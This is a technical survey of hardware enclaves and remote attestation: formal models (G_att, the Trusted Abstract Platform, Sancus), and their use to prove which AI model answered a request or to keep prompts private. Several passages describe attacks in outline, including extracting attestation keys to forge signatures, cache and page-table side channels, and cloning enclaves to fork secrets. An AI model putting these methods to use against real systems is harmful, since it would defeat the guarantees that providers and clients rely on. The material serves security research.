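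The leak goes only to the host. It excludes any random bits used for signing, because $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ computes the signature outside the program. This exclusion is essential because, in a signature based on Schnorr's protocol, where $z = k + ew$, anyone who learns a single $k$ can compute the signing key $w = (z - k)/e$.

In Martinico and Kohlweiss's version, the enclave starts out opaque, and a corrupt host can switch the leak on. Random bits drawn before then stay hidden. They also describe a stronger leak that includes the program's working memory and would expose an old key if it were still stored there.

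### Proving a fact to someone else

Suppose a researcher has found an input $w$ that crashes a widely used program and wants to sell it. The buyer wants evidence before paying, and the researcher doesn't want to reveal $w$ before being paid. A transparent enclave on the researcher's own machine solves this:

1. They agree on a checking program, which runs the target software on an input and outputs "crashes" if it crashes.
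2. The researcher installs the checking program in the enclave and enters $w$.
3. The researcher sends the buyer the output with its signature.
4. The buyer verifies the signature and confirms that it covers the agreed program.

The buyer can rely on the result because the host can neither interfere with the check nor sign a false output. The buyer learns nothing else about $w$, because the signature covers the program and the output but not the input. The enclave leaks $w$ only to the researcher, who already had it. The same procedure works for any statement that a program can check, and it takes little more computation than running the check once.

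To show that the buyer learns nothing, a UC proof also needs a simulator that can produce a convincing signature without knowing $w$. Tramèr and colleagues gave each protocol its own copy of the functionality, which lets the simulator sign whatever it needs. Pass and colleagues rebuilt the constructions to work with a shared key, which requires both parties to have a processor.

### Commitments with a shared key

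Their commitment protocol shows what changes when an enclave leaks its secrets. In the obvious design, the committer gives a bit $b$ to an enclave on the committer's own machine. The enclave stores $b$, signs a receipt, and later signs $b$ to open the commitment. The receipt doesn't depend on $b$, so the receiver learns nothing from it, and the enclave will open only the bit it stored.

But the simulator has to produce the receipt before it knows $b$, so it must store a dummy bit. When it learns the real $b$, it needs a signature on a bit that the enclave may not hold. Pass and colleagues say that nobody knows how to prove this design secure. Their version adds a trapdoor, using a one-way function $\mathrm{owf}$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert:

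1. The receiver picks a random $x$ and gives it to the receiver's own enclave, which returns $c = \mathrm{owf}(x)$ with an attestation. The receiver sends both to the committer.
2. The committer verifies the attestation and gives $b$ and $c$ to the committer's enclave, which stores them and signs $c$. The receiver checks that this is the right $c$.
3. To open the commitment, the committer asks the enclave to sign $b$. If the caller instead supplies a bit $b'$ and an $x$ with $\mathrm{owf}(x) = c$, the enclave signs $b'$.

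An honest receiver never reveals $x$, so a dishonest committer can't use the exception in step 3. The simulator can, because a corrupt receiver must send $x$ to an enclave to get $c$ attested, and the simulator sees that message. Transparency does no harm because $x$ leaks only to the receiver and $b$ only to the committer. A similar trapdoor works for zero-knowledge proofs if the checking program accepts either a valid $w$ or the verifier's $x$.

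An opening convinces only the receiver, because a third party can't rule out that the receiver told the committer the trapdoor $x$. The protocol also requires that the enclave's memory can't be rolled back. Otherwise, a committer could return the enclave to its state before step 2, enter the opposite bit with the same $c$, and open that bit instead.

### Which model ran, and what the client asked

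A provider with its own servers can use a transparent enclave to prove which model answered. The enclave program contains the commitment $c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$. For each request, the provider enters $W$, $r$, the prompt $x$ and the client's nonce $n$. The program checks that $W$ and $r$ open $c$, computes $y = f_W(x)$ with a random seed derived from $x$ and $n$, and outputs $(c, H(x, n), y)$. The hardware signature on this output replaces the SNARK in a commit-and-prove scheme.

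None of these steps needs a secret inside the enclave. The host sees the weights, which is harmless if the host is the provider. But if the provider rents the server, the cloud company is the host and can copy the weights.

The hardware key must sign every reply, or a hash covering a batch of replies. Many systems instead attest the enclave's own public key once and sign replies with the matching private key. In a transparent enclave, the host can compute that private key from $\rho$ and sign any reply. An encrypted channel into the enclave doesn't help, because a host that knows the channel's key can replace the answers sent through it.

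The same leak exposes the client's prompt. If the enclave and the client agree on a key $g^{ab}$ by exchanging $g^a$ and $g^b$, the host reads the enclave's secret $a$ from $\rho$, computes $(g^b)^a$ and decrypts the prompt. A different protocol wouldn't prevent this, because the host can read everything the enclave holds except the attestation key, so it can decrypt whatever the enclave program can.

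### Between full secrecy and full leakage

In *Practically Efficient Private Set Intersection From Trusted Hardware with Side-Channels*, Dörre, Mechler and Müller-Quade (2023) consider the transparent model too pessimistic. The quoting enclave that signs SGX attestations is much like any other enclave on the chip, except that Intel wrote its code with great care. If careful code can protect a signing key, it can plausibly protect an encryption key too. Their almost-transparent enclaves therefore leak everything except the internal workings of a few secure operations, namely key exchange and symmetric encryption.

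This required a new definition of the leak. *On (not) Trusting Trusted Hardware* (Dörre, 2025) gives an example in which two enclaves agree on a key through the secure operations. Alice gives a secret to her enclave, which encrypts it and sends it to Bob's. Bob's enclave decrypts it and runs a computation whose memory accesses depend on it. Bob could learn the secret from those accesses, so a realistic model should reveal it to him. A model that leaks only random bits reveals nothing, because the computation uses none. Under the new definition, an enclave also leaks its memory before each call and the result of every secure operation.

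A decrypted prompt is the result of a secure operation, so it leaks as well. Almost-transparent enclaves are useful only for tasks in which they can work on data that stays encrypted. The main example is private set intersection, in which Alice learns which entries her list shares with Bob's and Bob learns nothing about hers except its length. The protocol uses deterministic encryption, so equal entries give equal ciphertexts:

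1. Alice and Bob agree on keys $k_1$ and $k_3$. Their enclaves agree on a key $k_2$, which Bob's enclave reveals to him but Alice's keeps from her.
2. Alice encrypts her entries under $k_1$ and gives them to her enclave. It will add a second layer of encryption under $k_2$, for one list only.
3. Bob encrypts his entries under $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ in turn, sorts the results and gives them to his enclave. The enclave hashes them and signs the hashes, which Bob sends to Alice.
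4. Alice collects her doubly encrypted entries, adds the layer under $k_3$, hashes them and looks for matches.

Alice can't test guesses about Bob's other entries, because she lacks $k_2$ and her enclave won't accept a second list. With about 16.8 million entries on each side, the protocol took 7.3 seconds, including 2 seconds of setup. It sent roughly 64 bits per entry, compared with 300 for a leading protocol that uses no special hardware.

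Dörre and colleagues also define semi-honest enclaves, which follow their programs but leak every input, output and random bit to an outsider, such as the manufacturer or a government agency. The intersection protocol still stays private if Alice and Bob are both honest, because the enclaves never see an entry without its layer of encryption under $k_1$. An enclave that runs a language model has to process the prompt unencrypted, so a semi-honest enclave would leak it.

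Dörre's thesis applies the same idea to training a decision tree on data from two parties. With fully secure enclaves, the protocol leaks nothing. If the enclaves reveal their memory accesses, it leaks some information about the data. If they reveal everything, it leaks as much as the same protocol would without enclaves, but still preserves some privacy.

### Extracting the attestation key

The transparent and almost-transparent models both assume that the signing key never leaves the hardware. In 2025, three attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail broke that assumption for attackers with physical access to a server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) reports that such attacks extracted SGX attestation keys, in some cases with equipment costing under \$1,000. The attacks also affect Intel's TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines but relies on SGX for attestation.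 One SGX enclave creates the key that signs TDX attestations, and another certifies it. Battering RAM and TEE.fail also affected AMD's SEV-SNP.

These attacks break different guarantees of $G_{\mathrm{att}}$. All three could expose data in an enclave's memory, so the host could learn more than the program's outputs. The transparent model already allows this. Battering RAM could also alter memory, so the host could change what the program computed. The transparent model still requires *resume* to run the signed program on the memory left by the previous call, and this attack breaks that guarantee. Extracting an attestation key breaks the guarantee that only the hardware can sign.

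An attacker who holds $\mathrm{msk}$ can choose any answer $y'$ and compute $\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{msk}}(idx, eid, prog, y')$ without running an enclave, and the client's check will succeed. This breaks the transparent model's only guarantee, which is that signatures are honest. It also breaks the full model, including its secrecy guarantee, because the attacker can attest its own public key as though an enclave had generated it, and clients will then encrypt their prompts to the attacker.

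Dörre points out that one insecure enclave is enough to forge attestations, even if the others are secure. Real chips have individual keys, so a manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft, and a provider that attacks its own server has no reason to report it.

Intel and AMD replied that active tampering with the memory bus is outside their threat models. Their memory encryption is meant to stop passive physical attacks, such as reading data from memory chips after the power goes off. The reply accurately describes what they promised, but it helps some clients more than others. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may be willing to assume that the company's staff won't tamper with them. A client of an AI provider that owns its servers can't assume this, because the provider is the party it wants to check. Sealed-glass proofs have the same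 difficulty. The prover owns the machine, so it has nothing to hide from the enclave, but owning the machine also makes it possible to extract the key.

Some designers have responded by making enclaves optional. *Crossroads* (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026) describes a system for holding assets from many blockchains, and cites attacks that allow forged attestations. A committee jointly controls the signing keys, and the system is secure as long as an attacker corrupts too few members to sign. Enclaves only add a further layer of defense. Juels also co-wrote *Sealed-Glass Proofs*.

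### Attesting where the machine is

Rezabek and colleagues keep the enclave and add evidence of its location. An ordinary attestation doesn't show whether the chip is in a guarded data center or the operator's basement. Their design supplements it with a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records and signs hashes of the software a machine starts. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key.

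The TDX attestation and the TPM statement contain overlapping hashes of the virtual machine's firmware, operating system and later software. The client verifies both signature chains and checks that the hashes agree. The design also locks the TPM's signing key to the recorded state of the host's software. These measures are meant to stop an operator from combining a TPM statement from a rented cloud server with a TDX attestation from a machine at home.

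Rezabek and colleagues use the AGATE framework to prove that the design is as secure as an ideal TEE that also attests its location, even if the host's software is malicious. They built it for TDX servers on Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine at launch but has no comparable record of software loaded later.

The client must now trust the cloud company to keep attackers away from its servers and to certify only TPMs that it protects. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company is a disinterested party, because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by physically attacking its own servers than it could gain. This argument is plausible when an AI provider rents servers from an unrelated company, but much weaker when the company that owns the data center also serves the model, since it then has an interest in the result.

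They also say that if the link to the TPM fails, the client still has the ordinary TEE guarantee. But an attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the TDX attestation, so the client would then depend entirely on the TPM statement. Evidence of location also doesn't protect against software attacks. Rezabek and colleagues cite work in which a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, extracted secrets from enclave memory without physical access. Such an attack would expose prompts, but hardware signatures on individual replies would still show which model ran.

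Dörre's thesis also offers a way to rely less on any one manufacturer. Its system records everything unpredictable that happens while a virtual machine runs, such as its inputs and their timing. A second machine, which can come from a different vendor, uses the record to repeat the run and check the result. The result is secure if either machine is honest. For a client checking an AI provider, the second machine would have to be outside the provider's control. Its operator would need the weights, and somebody would have to pay for the inference twice.

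## The Trusted Abstract Platform: isolation as a property of machine states

The ideal processor $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ keeps every enclave's memory in a table that the host cannot edit. On a real processor, the operating system and the enclaves use the same physical memory, so the processor has to check each access and block those that aren't allowed. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) models these checks. Its Trusted Abstract Platform (TAP) is a simplified processor, written as a state machine, with the features that Intel's SGX and MIT's research processor Sanctum have in common. The paper proves that the TAP runs enclaves securely and that models of SGX and Sanctum behave like the TAP. The security results therefore carry over to both models, although for SGX only against a weaker attacker.

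### The enclave and its attacker

A machine state $q$ records everything in the machine at one moment, including registers, memory and page tables, which translate the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones. For an enclave $e$, the model picks out four parts of the state:

- $E_e(q)$ is the enclave's own state: its private memory, registers, current position in the program and fixed configuration.
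- $I_e(q)$ is its input: the memory outside the enclave that it can read, plus any random number that the processor gives it in that step.
- $O_e(q)$ is its output: the memory outside the enclave that it can write.
- $A_e(q)$ is the attacker's state, which covers the operating system and all other enclaves.

The attacker controls all software outside $e$. It can pause the enclave between any two instructions and change anything in the rest of the machine. The relation $\mathit{tamper}$ contains the pair $(q, q')$ if the attacker can take the machine from $q$ to $q'$. By definition, such a pair must satisfy $E_e(q) = E_e(q')$, so the attacker can change the enclave's inputs but not its state. This is an assumption that a proof about a particular processor has to justify. The function $\mathit{obs}_e(q)$ gives what the user expects the attacker to see, which is at least the enclave's output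 and possibly some side channels.

A trace is a sequence of machine states. The enclave's own trace includes only the states in which $e$ is running, and records the enclave's input, state and output in each. The enclave's next state depends only on its current state and input, so the initial state and the sequence of inputs determine the whole trace. The meaning of the program, written $[\![e]\!]$, is the set of traces from its initial state under every possible sequence of inputs. The set includes unfinished traces because the attacker can stop the enclave at any time.

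As an example, an enclave could run a small guessing game. It asks the processor for a random digit $d$, stores it privately and sets a counter $n$ to 0. In each later round it reads a guess $g$ from outside memory. If $n$ is below 3, it adds 1 to $n$ and outputs 1 if $g = d$ and 0 otherwise. Once $n$ reaches 3, it outputs 0. If $d = 3$ and the host guesses 5 and then 3, the outputs are 0 and 1, and $n$ ends at 2. $[\![e]\!]$ contains this trace but no trace in which $n$ falls back to 0.

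### Secure remote execution and its three parts

A platform provides secure remote execution of $e$ if every trace of $e$ on that platform belongs to $[\![e]\!]$ and the attacker sees only what $\mathit{obs}_e$ allows. Under this definition, the host can refuse to run $e$, but the user will notice because no attested reply arrives. The host can also run $e$ any number of times.

Subramanyan and colleagues split this property into three that are easier to prove. The first, secure measurement, says that the hash $\mu(e)$ identifies the program. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are states in which the enclaves $e_1$ and $e_2$ have not yet taken a step, then

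$$\mu(e_1) = \mu(e_2) \iff E_{e_1}(q_1) = E_{e_2}(q_2).$$

A host that edits the game to allow 30 guesses therefore gets a different measurement. Secure measurement also requires determinism, which means that two enclaves with the same initial state and inputs go through the same states and produce the same outputs.

Integrity compares two traces, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, of the same enclave. Let $\pi[i]$ be the state at position $i$, and let $R$ be the set of positions at which the enclave runs, which must be the same in both traces. (This doesn't weaken the attacker, which can fill the shorter trace with steps that do nothing.) Integrity says that

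$$E_e(\pi_1[0]) = E_e(\pi_2[0]) \;\wedge\; \forall i \in R.\; I_e(\pi_1[i]) = I_e(\pi_2[i])$$
$$\Longrightarrow\quad \forall i.\; E_e(\pi_1[i]) = E_e(\pi_2[i]) \;\wedge\; O_e(\pi_1[i]) = O_e(\pi_2[i]).$$

The formula allows the attacker to act differently in the two traces. For example, two runs of the game might both have $d = 3$ and guesses 5 and 3. In one run, the operating system does nothing else. In the other, it interrupts the enclave after every instruction, launches twenty more enclaves and rewrites its own page tables. Integrity requires $d$, $n$ and the outputs to match throughout. If the operating system could reset $n$, the runs could differ and the property would fail.

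Confidentiality is a form of noninterference. The two enclaves have different secrets, while the attacker makes the same moves in both traces:

$$A_{e_1}(\pi_1[0]) = A_{e_2}(\pi_2[0]) \;\wedge\; \forall i \in R.\; \mathit{obs}_{e_1}(\pi_1[i+1]) = \mathit{obs}_{e_2}(\pi_2[i+1])$$
$$\Longrightarrow\quad \forall i.\; A_{e_1}(\pi_1[i]) = A_{e_2}(\pi_2[i]).$$

Suppose $d$ is 3 in one run and 7 in the other, and the host guesses 1 and then 2. Both runs output 0 twice, so the attacker must end up in the same state in both and can't tell which digit the enclave holds. If the host then guesses 3, the outputs differ, and the formula no longer requires the attacker's states to match. Confidentiality therefore rules out leaks by the processor, but a program can still reveal its secrets through its outputs.

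Together the three properties imply secure remote execution. Suppose the user sends $e$ over an untrusted network and the server launches some enclave $e'$. If $\mu(e') \neq \mu(e)$, the user rejects it. If the measurements are equal, the two enclaves have the same initial state, and by determinism $[\![e']\!] = [\![e]\!]$. By integrity, the attacker affects the enclave's execution only through the inputs it supplies, so the trace of $e'$ is one that $e$ would have produced undisturbed on those inputs, and therefore belongs to $[\![e]\!]$. Confidentiality limits what the attacker sees to $\mathit{obs}_e$.

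### The platform's operations

The TAP has memory, registers, a cache and page tables. It also has a map, $\mathit{owner}$, that assigns each physical address to one enclave or to the operating system. If $\mathit{owner}[p] = e$, the processor refuses any access to $p$ while other software is running. The operating system manages enclaves through a few operations:

- *launch* creates an enclave from memory that the operating system gives up, and measures it.
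- *enter* starts the enclave at its fixed entry point, and *exit* returns control to the caller.
- *pause* interrupts the enclave and saves its registers, and *resume* continues from there.
- *destroy* erases the enclave's memory before the operating system gets it back.

The enclave itself can call *attest* on data $x$. The processor signs $x$ and $\mu(e)$ with a key specific to the chip.

Small mistakes in these operations can break the security properties. Suppose a program writes 5 to virtual address 100, writes 9 to address 200, and then reads address 100. It should read 5, but if the host could map both addresses to the same physical word, it would read 9. Both addresses initially hold 0 under either mapping, so an enclave with the shared mapping would have the same measurement as one without it but behave differently. *Launch* therefore fails if two of the enclave's private addresses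 map to the same physical word.

### Three attackers

The TAP models three attackers. Attacker $M$ can read only memory outside the enclave. Attacker $MC$ also uses the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The cache is divided into sets, and each physical address belongs to one set. An attacker can fill a set with its own data, let the enclave run, and then check whether the data is still there. If it isn't, the enclave has used an address in that set. Attacker $MCP$ also reads the enclave's page tables, where the processor marks each page the enclave uses.

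Integrity holds against all three attackers. Confidentiality holds against $M$ without further conditions. Against $MC$, it holds if the enclave never shares a cache set with other software:

$$\mathit{owner}[p_1] = e \;\wedge\; \mathit{owner}[p_2] \neq e \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathit{set}(p_1) \neq \mathit{set}(p_2).$$

Against $MCP$, the processor must also keep the enclave's page tables private.

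| Attacker | What it uses | What confidentiality requires | Sanctum model | SGX model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Memory outside the enclave | Nothing further | Secure | Secure |
| $MC$ | Also the cache | Separate cache sets | Secure | Not secure |
| $MCP$ | Also the page tables | Separate cache sets and private page tables | Secure | Not secure |

### The machine-checked proofs

Subramanyan and colleagues wrote their models for Boogie, a program verifier that turns annotated programs into logical formulas, and checked the formulas with the automatic solver Z3. Because Boogie reasons about one run of a program, while integrity and confidentiality compare two, the team wrote programs that run two copies of the TAP side by side and assert that the relevant parts of their states stay equal.

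The models take about 4,800 lines and the proofs about 4,300. Z3 checks everything in 260 seconds, including 194 for the confidentiality proof. People did most of the work beforehand by writing 935 annotations. Many of these are invariants, facts that hold in every reachable state and that the solver needs to complete the proof.

The results for SGX and Sanctum use refinement. Write $s \sim q$ if the chip model's state $s$ corresponds to the TAP's state $q$. The initial states must correspond, and whenever $s \sim q$ and the chip steps from $s$ to $s'$, one of two things must hold:

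$$s' \sim q \quad\text{or}\quad \exists q'.\; q \to q' \;\wedge\; s' \sim q'.$$

The first option lets the chip take several steps for one step of the TAP. This is necessary because both chips need several calls to do what *launch* does in one step.

Refinement doesn't always preserve secrecy. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, warns that a specification's free choices can hide a leak. For example, a specification might let a device output either 0 or 1, whatever its secret bit is. This specification looks safe because the possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but a device that always outputs its secret bit refines it, since both outputs are allowed. The TAP's properties avoid this problem because they hold for every pair of traces that meets their conditions. A refinement can remove some of the TAP's behaviors but can't add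 any, so the properties still hold for every remaining pair.

### Why SGX refines only a leakier platform

Sanctum divides memory into regions that use separate cache sets and gives each region to one owner at a time. A small trusted program, the security monitor, places an enclave's page tables inside the enclave's own region. Subramanyan and colleagues proved that every operation in their Sanctum model matches one on the TAP and that the condition on cache sets holds, so the model is secure against all three attackers.

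On SGX, the operating system manages the enclave's page tables and can read the marks that the processor leaves in them. If the guessing game kept a table with one page for each digit and looked up page $d$, the operating system could find $d$ by checking which page was marked. On a TAP with private page tables, the operating system cannot read those entries. The SGX model therefore has a behavior that this TAP lacks, so it does not refine this TAP. The TAP also has a setting that makes the entries readable, and SGX refines that version. SGX enclaves also share cache sets with other software, so the confidentiality theorem applies to them only for attacker $M$.

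As with a transparent enclave, these leaks matter to a client who wants to keep a prompt secret, but not to one who only wants to know which AI model answered. The SGX result guarantees the prompt's secrecy only against an attacker who ignores the cache and page tables, which a cloud operator has no reason to do.

### Limits, and later work that lifts some of them

These proofs apply to models, not to physical chips. The SGX model follows Intel's programming manual, omits memory encryption and assumes that SGX measures enclaves correctly. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted cryptographic keys from SGX enclaves. As Lau explains, it exploited speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions come next, executes them early and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache. The TAP has no speculative execution, so Foreshadow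 doesn't contradict the theorem, but real SGX chips were much less secure than the model.

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, closed much of this gap for a processor of their own. They verified a multicore design that a compiler can turn into circuits, whereas the TAP has one core and single-threaded enclaves. In their specification, each enclave runs on a separate machine, which is discarded when switching to another enclave. The design is secure if its communication with the outside world matches the specification's in every clock cycle. The specification contains no shared cache or predictor, so the proof also rules out leaks through shared parts of the chip that nobody has discovered yet.

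Working at this level can expose bugs that a model like the TAP cannot represent. For example, a designer could speed up clearing the cache by labeling each entry with a counter and ignoring entries with old labels. After enough switches, the counter overflows and old entries become valid again. Lau and colleagues point out that tests could miss this bug, but their specification rules it out.

The proof took about 12,550 lines for a 2,410-line design. Lau and colleagues deliberately separated isolation from correctness, so the proof doesn't show that the processor computes correctly. A processor that added numbers wrongly in the same way for every enclave could still satisfy the isolation property. The result therefore doesn't replace the TAP's guarantee that an enclave's trace belongs to $[\![e]\!]$.

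The TAP also restricts each physical address to one owner, so enclaves can't share memory. A provider that gives each user a separate enclave therefore needs a copy of the AI model in every enclave, which uses a lot of memory. *Cerberus* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adds two operations to the TAP. *Snapshot* freezes an enclave and makes its memory read-only. *Clone* creates a new enclave that reads the frozen memory and gets private copies of any pages it changes. A provider could load the weights once, take a snapshot and make a clone for each user.

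This changes a central invariant. In the original TAP, an enclave can use an address as private memory only if it owns that address. In Cerberus, the owner can be either the enclave or the one snapshot from which it descends. Lee and colleagues allowed only one snapshot per enclave because more would have required statements of the form "for every address there is some snapshot that owns it", which the solver handles badly. Moving the TAP to a newer verifier, UCLID5, took them three person-months of part-time work, and the extension took roughly three more. Checking the extended model and its proofs takes 54 minutes, compared with 13 for the version they started from. They proved secure remote execution again, but only against attacker $M$, and kept the restriction to a single core.

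The TAP also assumes that hashes never collide and that nobody can forge an attestation. Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) addressed the second assumption in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*. In their model, an attacker can request attestations and wins by producing a valid one that it didn't receive. They gave a machine-checked proof that reduces the security of attestation to that of the signature scheme. They assumed that the scheme is secure because they found that proving it in their framework was not feasible.

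None of these proofs guarantees that the host will run the enclave or deliver its reply. The TAP also assumes that only software can change memory, so it doesn't cover physical attacks such as Battering RAM. Integrity stops the host from rolling back the memory of a live enclave, but not from restoring an old copy of data that the enclave saved to disk.

### What isolation models and UC models can each state

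Subramanyan and colleagues leave the cryptography of attestation to Pass and colleagues, who assume the processor's isolation. Neither paper proves that the TAP achieves $G_{\mathrm{att}}$, so the two together don't show that a protocol proved secure with $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ is secure on Sanctum, or on SGX against attacker $M$.

$G_{\mathrm{att}}$ treats each call to an enclave as a single step, so it can't represent an interrupt halfway through a program, two virtual addresses for one word of memory, or a shared cache set. The TAP represents all of these, but it describes only one machine and has no probabilities, so it can't be used to state that a protocol between two companies hides their bids from each other, or that a client can deny having taken part in a conversation.

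In the guessing game, a host with three guesses should find the digit with probability 3/10. Secure remote execution doesn't guarantee this, because the TAP treats random numbers as inputs and $[\![e]\!]$ contains traces for every value they could take. A processor whose random number generator always returned 3 would still satisfy the property, although a host that knew this would always win. Subramanyan and colleagues assume separately that the generator is secure, whereas the definition of $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ includes fair random bits.

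Cerberus adds another problem, because the operating system can call *Clone* at any time. Suppose it waits until the game has drawn $d$ and then makes three clones. The original and the clones all hold the same digit and allow three guesses each, so the host has twelve guesses, enough to try all ten digits. Secure remote execution still holds, because it constrains each enclave's trace separately and each trace belongs to $[\![e]\!]$. But this is the forking attack that the original $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ excludes and that Steel's weaker version allows. Lee and colleagues make programmers responsible for keeping secrets out of an enclave until it has been cloned, which is difficult if the host chooses when to clone.

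The TAP's attestations also differ from those of $G_{\mathrm{att}}$. A program on the TAP can include in its own data the session name and enclave identifier that $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ signs. But it can't hide which chip signed, so the TAP lacks the anonymity that the two-party protocol of Pass and colleagues needs.

A proof connecting the two models would have to show that the TAP, with a specific signature scheme and random number generator, is indistinguishable from $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ to any attacker. For SGX this is impossible in general if the host watches the cache, because what it sees can depend on secrets that $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ doesn't reveal. In that case, the proof would have to use a weaker functionality in place of $G_{\mathrm{att}}$, such as a transparent enclave or one of the variants in the AGATE framework.

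Even two guarantees about the same hardware may not combine as expected. Lau and colleagues consider a processor with strong isolation running a program whose own running time doesn't depend on secrets. The processor must clear its cache before switching to another enclave, and the time this takes can depend on which entries the program changed. The next enclave can then learn something from the delay. Always taking the same time to clear the cache would fix this, but might reduce performance too much.

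*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a combined proof for a capability machine, a processor on which a program can reach memory only through unforgeable tokens called capabilities. In one example, a client asks untrusted code to start an enclave that computes 42. The client checks the enclave's identity and its attested result, then asserts that the result is 42. The proof first shows that the enclave's code attests only to 42. A general theorem about arbitrary code then shows that the untrusted code can't produce any other result that passes the client's check, so the assertion always holds. But the client and the enclave are on the same machine, and capabilities replace cryptographic signatures. A remote client would still need a proof that covers the signatures and the protocol.

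## Security proofs for real processors: Sancus, Arm CCA and AMD SEV

None of the three attackers in the Trusted Abstract Platform (TAP) can measure time. On a real processor, software outside an enclave can interrupt it and measure how long the processor takes to respond. This delay can reveal what the enclave was doing. Sancus, an open-source research processor from KU Leuven, is simple enough for a proof to cover its timing down to the clock cycle. It adds enclaves to the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller with at most 64 kilobytes of memory and no cache.

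Sancus allows or blocks each memory access based on where the current instruction is stored. Only instructions inside an enclave can use its data, and other software can enter the enclave only at its first instruction. The original design ignores interrupts while an enclave runs, so an enclave stuck in an infinite loop halts the whole machine. *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that accepts interrupts, with a proof that the change gives attackers no new power.

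### Interrupts that reveal nothing new

Suppose an enclave checks a password and, if it is correct, stores a value, which takes 4 cycles. If the password is wrong, the enclave runs two 1-cycle idle instructions and then a 2-cycle jump. The program takes 18 cycles in both cases, so its total running time doesn't reveal whether the password was correct. But the processor finishes its current instruction before it handles an interrupt, so an interrupt that arrives at the start of the branch waits 4 cycles if the password was correct and 1 cycle if it was wrong.

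The new design hides this difference by adding two waits. The longest instruction in the model takes six cycles. If the current instruction needs $d$ more cycles when the interrupt arrives, the processor waits $6 - d$ cycles before the interrupt handler starts and $d$ cycles after it returns.

| Cycles | Correct password | Wrong password |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the current instruction | 4 | 1 |
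| First wait | 2 | 5 |
| **Total before the handler** | **6** | **6** |
| Second wait | 4 | 1 |
| Rest of the program | 1 | 4 |
| **Total after the handler** | **5** | **5** |

Without the second wait, an attacker could time the rest of the program, which takes 1 cycle in one case and 4 in the other. An attacker might also count how often it can interrupt the enclave, so the processor treats the second wait like an instruction. Another interrupt can stop the wait, which then gets its own padding.

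### Full abstraction

The theorem compares two models of Sancus, $H$ without interrupts and $L$ with them. In each model, two enclaves are equivalent if no attacker can tell them apart. The attacker controls all memory outside the enclave and a connected device, which can be a cycle-accurate timer. Write $M_1 \simeq_H M_2$ if the enclaves $M_1$ and $M_2$ are equivalent without interrupts, and $M_1 \simeq_L M_2$ if they are equivalent with them. The theorem says that, for all $M_1$ and $M_2$,

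$$M_1 \simeq_H M_2 \iff M_1 \simeq_L M_2.$$

This property is called full abstraction. In the example, $M_1$ and $M_2$ could be two copies of the password checker with different passwords. If an attacker without interrupts can't distinguish them, an attacker with interrupts can't either.

The direction from $L$ to $H$ is easier, because an attacker who can use interrupts can also choose not to. For the other direction, Busi, Noorman and colleagues start with two enclaves that an attacker can tell apart in the interruptible model. They use the difference in what that attacker observes to construct a second attacker that tells the same enclaves apart without interrupts. This second attacker doesn't fit in the 64 kilobytes of memory, so the proof puts part of it in the connected device, whose memory the model doesn't limit.

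Full abstraction guarantees only that interrupts do not help an attacker learn more. Without the two idle cycles, the password checker would take 18 cycles for a correct password and 16 for a wrong one. An attacker with a timer could then distinguish the two copies on either version of Sancus. The theorem would still hold, so programmers remain responsible for preventing such leaks.

Busi, Noorman and colleagues chose to prove full abstraction, rather than only that noninterference survives the addition of interrupts, because full abstraction also protects enclaves whose code is secret. The proof exposed problems in the design. For example, one enclave might always return 0, while another reads the same outside address twice and returns the difference. Both return 0 unless an attacker can use an interrupt to change the value between the two reads, and so tell the enclaves apart. The new design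 therefore forbids enclaves from accessing outside memory. It also saves an interrupted enclave's registers where no software can reach them, because an enclave that could read the saved copy could detect the interrupt.

The hardware version needs about 21% more registers and 5% more logic than the original, mostly for saving the enclave's state. The proof was done by hand and concerns the mathematical models rather than this circuit. It covers a single enclave and leaves out attestation and cryptography. It depends on each instruction taking a predictable time, which isn't true of processors with caches or speculative execution. Busi, Noorman and colleagues expect the padding to make attacks on such processors harder, but they don't claim that the theorem would hold on those processors.

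### What "Mind the Gap" found

Two years later, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the real implementations of two designs with security proofs. One was the interruptible Sancus, on whose original paper Van Bulck and Piessens were co-authors. The other was VRASED, which lets a small device prove to a remote party what its memory contains. They found attacks on both that falsified properties the designers had proved. The underlying problems were of three kinds:

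- *Implementation-model mismatches*: the hardware behaves differently from the model.
- *Missing attacker capabilities*: a real attacker can do something that the model leaves out.
- *Deductive errors*: the argument that leads from the model to the security claim contains a mistake.

For Sancus, the study listed seven mismatches between the model and the implementation. Some concerned timing. The model assumed that instructions took at most 6 cycles, but one took 7, which is enough to disrupt the padding. Others concerned permissions. The hardware let enclaves use outside memory and change how interrupts behaved. It also allowed several enclaves, while the model had only one. Van Bulck (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, counts more than 16 mismatches and omissions across Sancus and VRASED, including those from a follow-up study.

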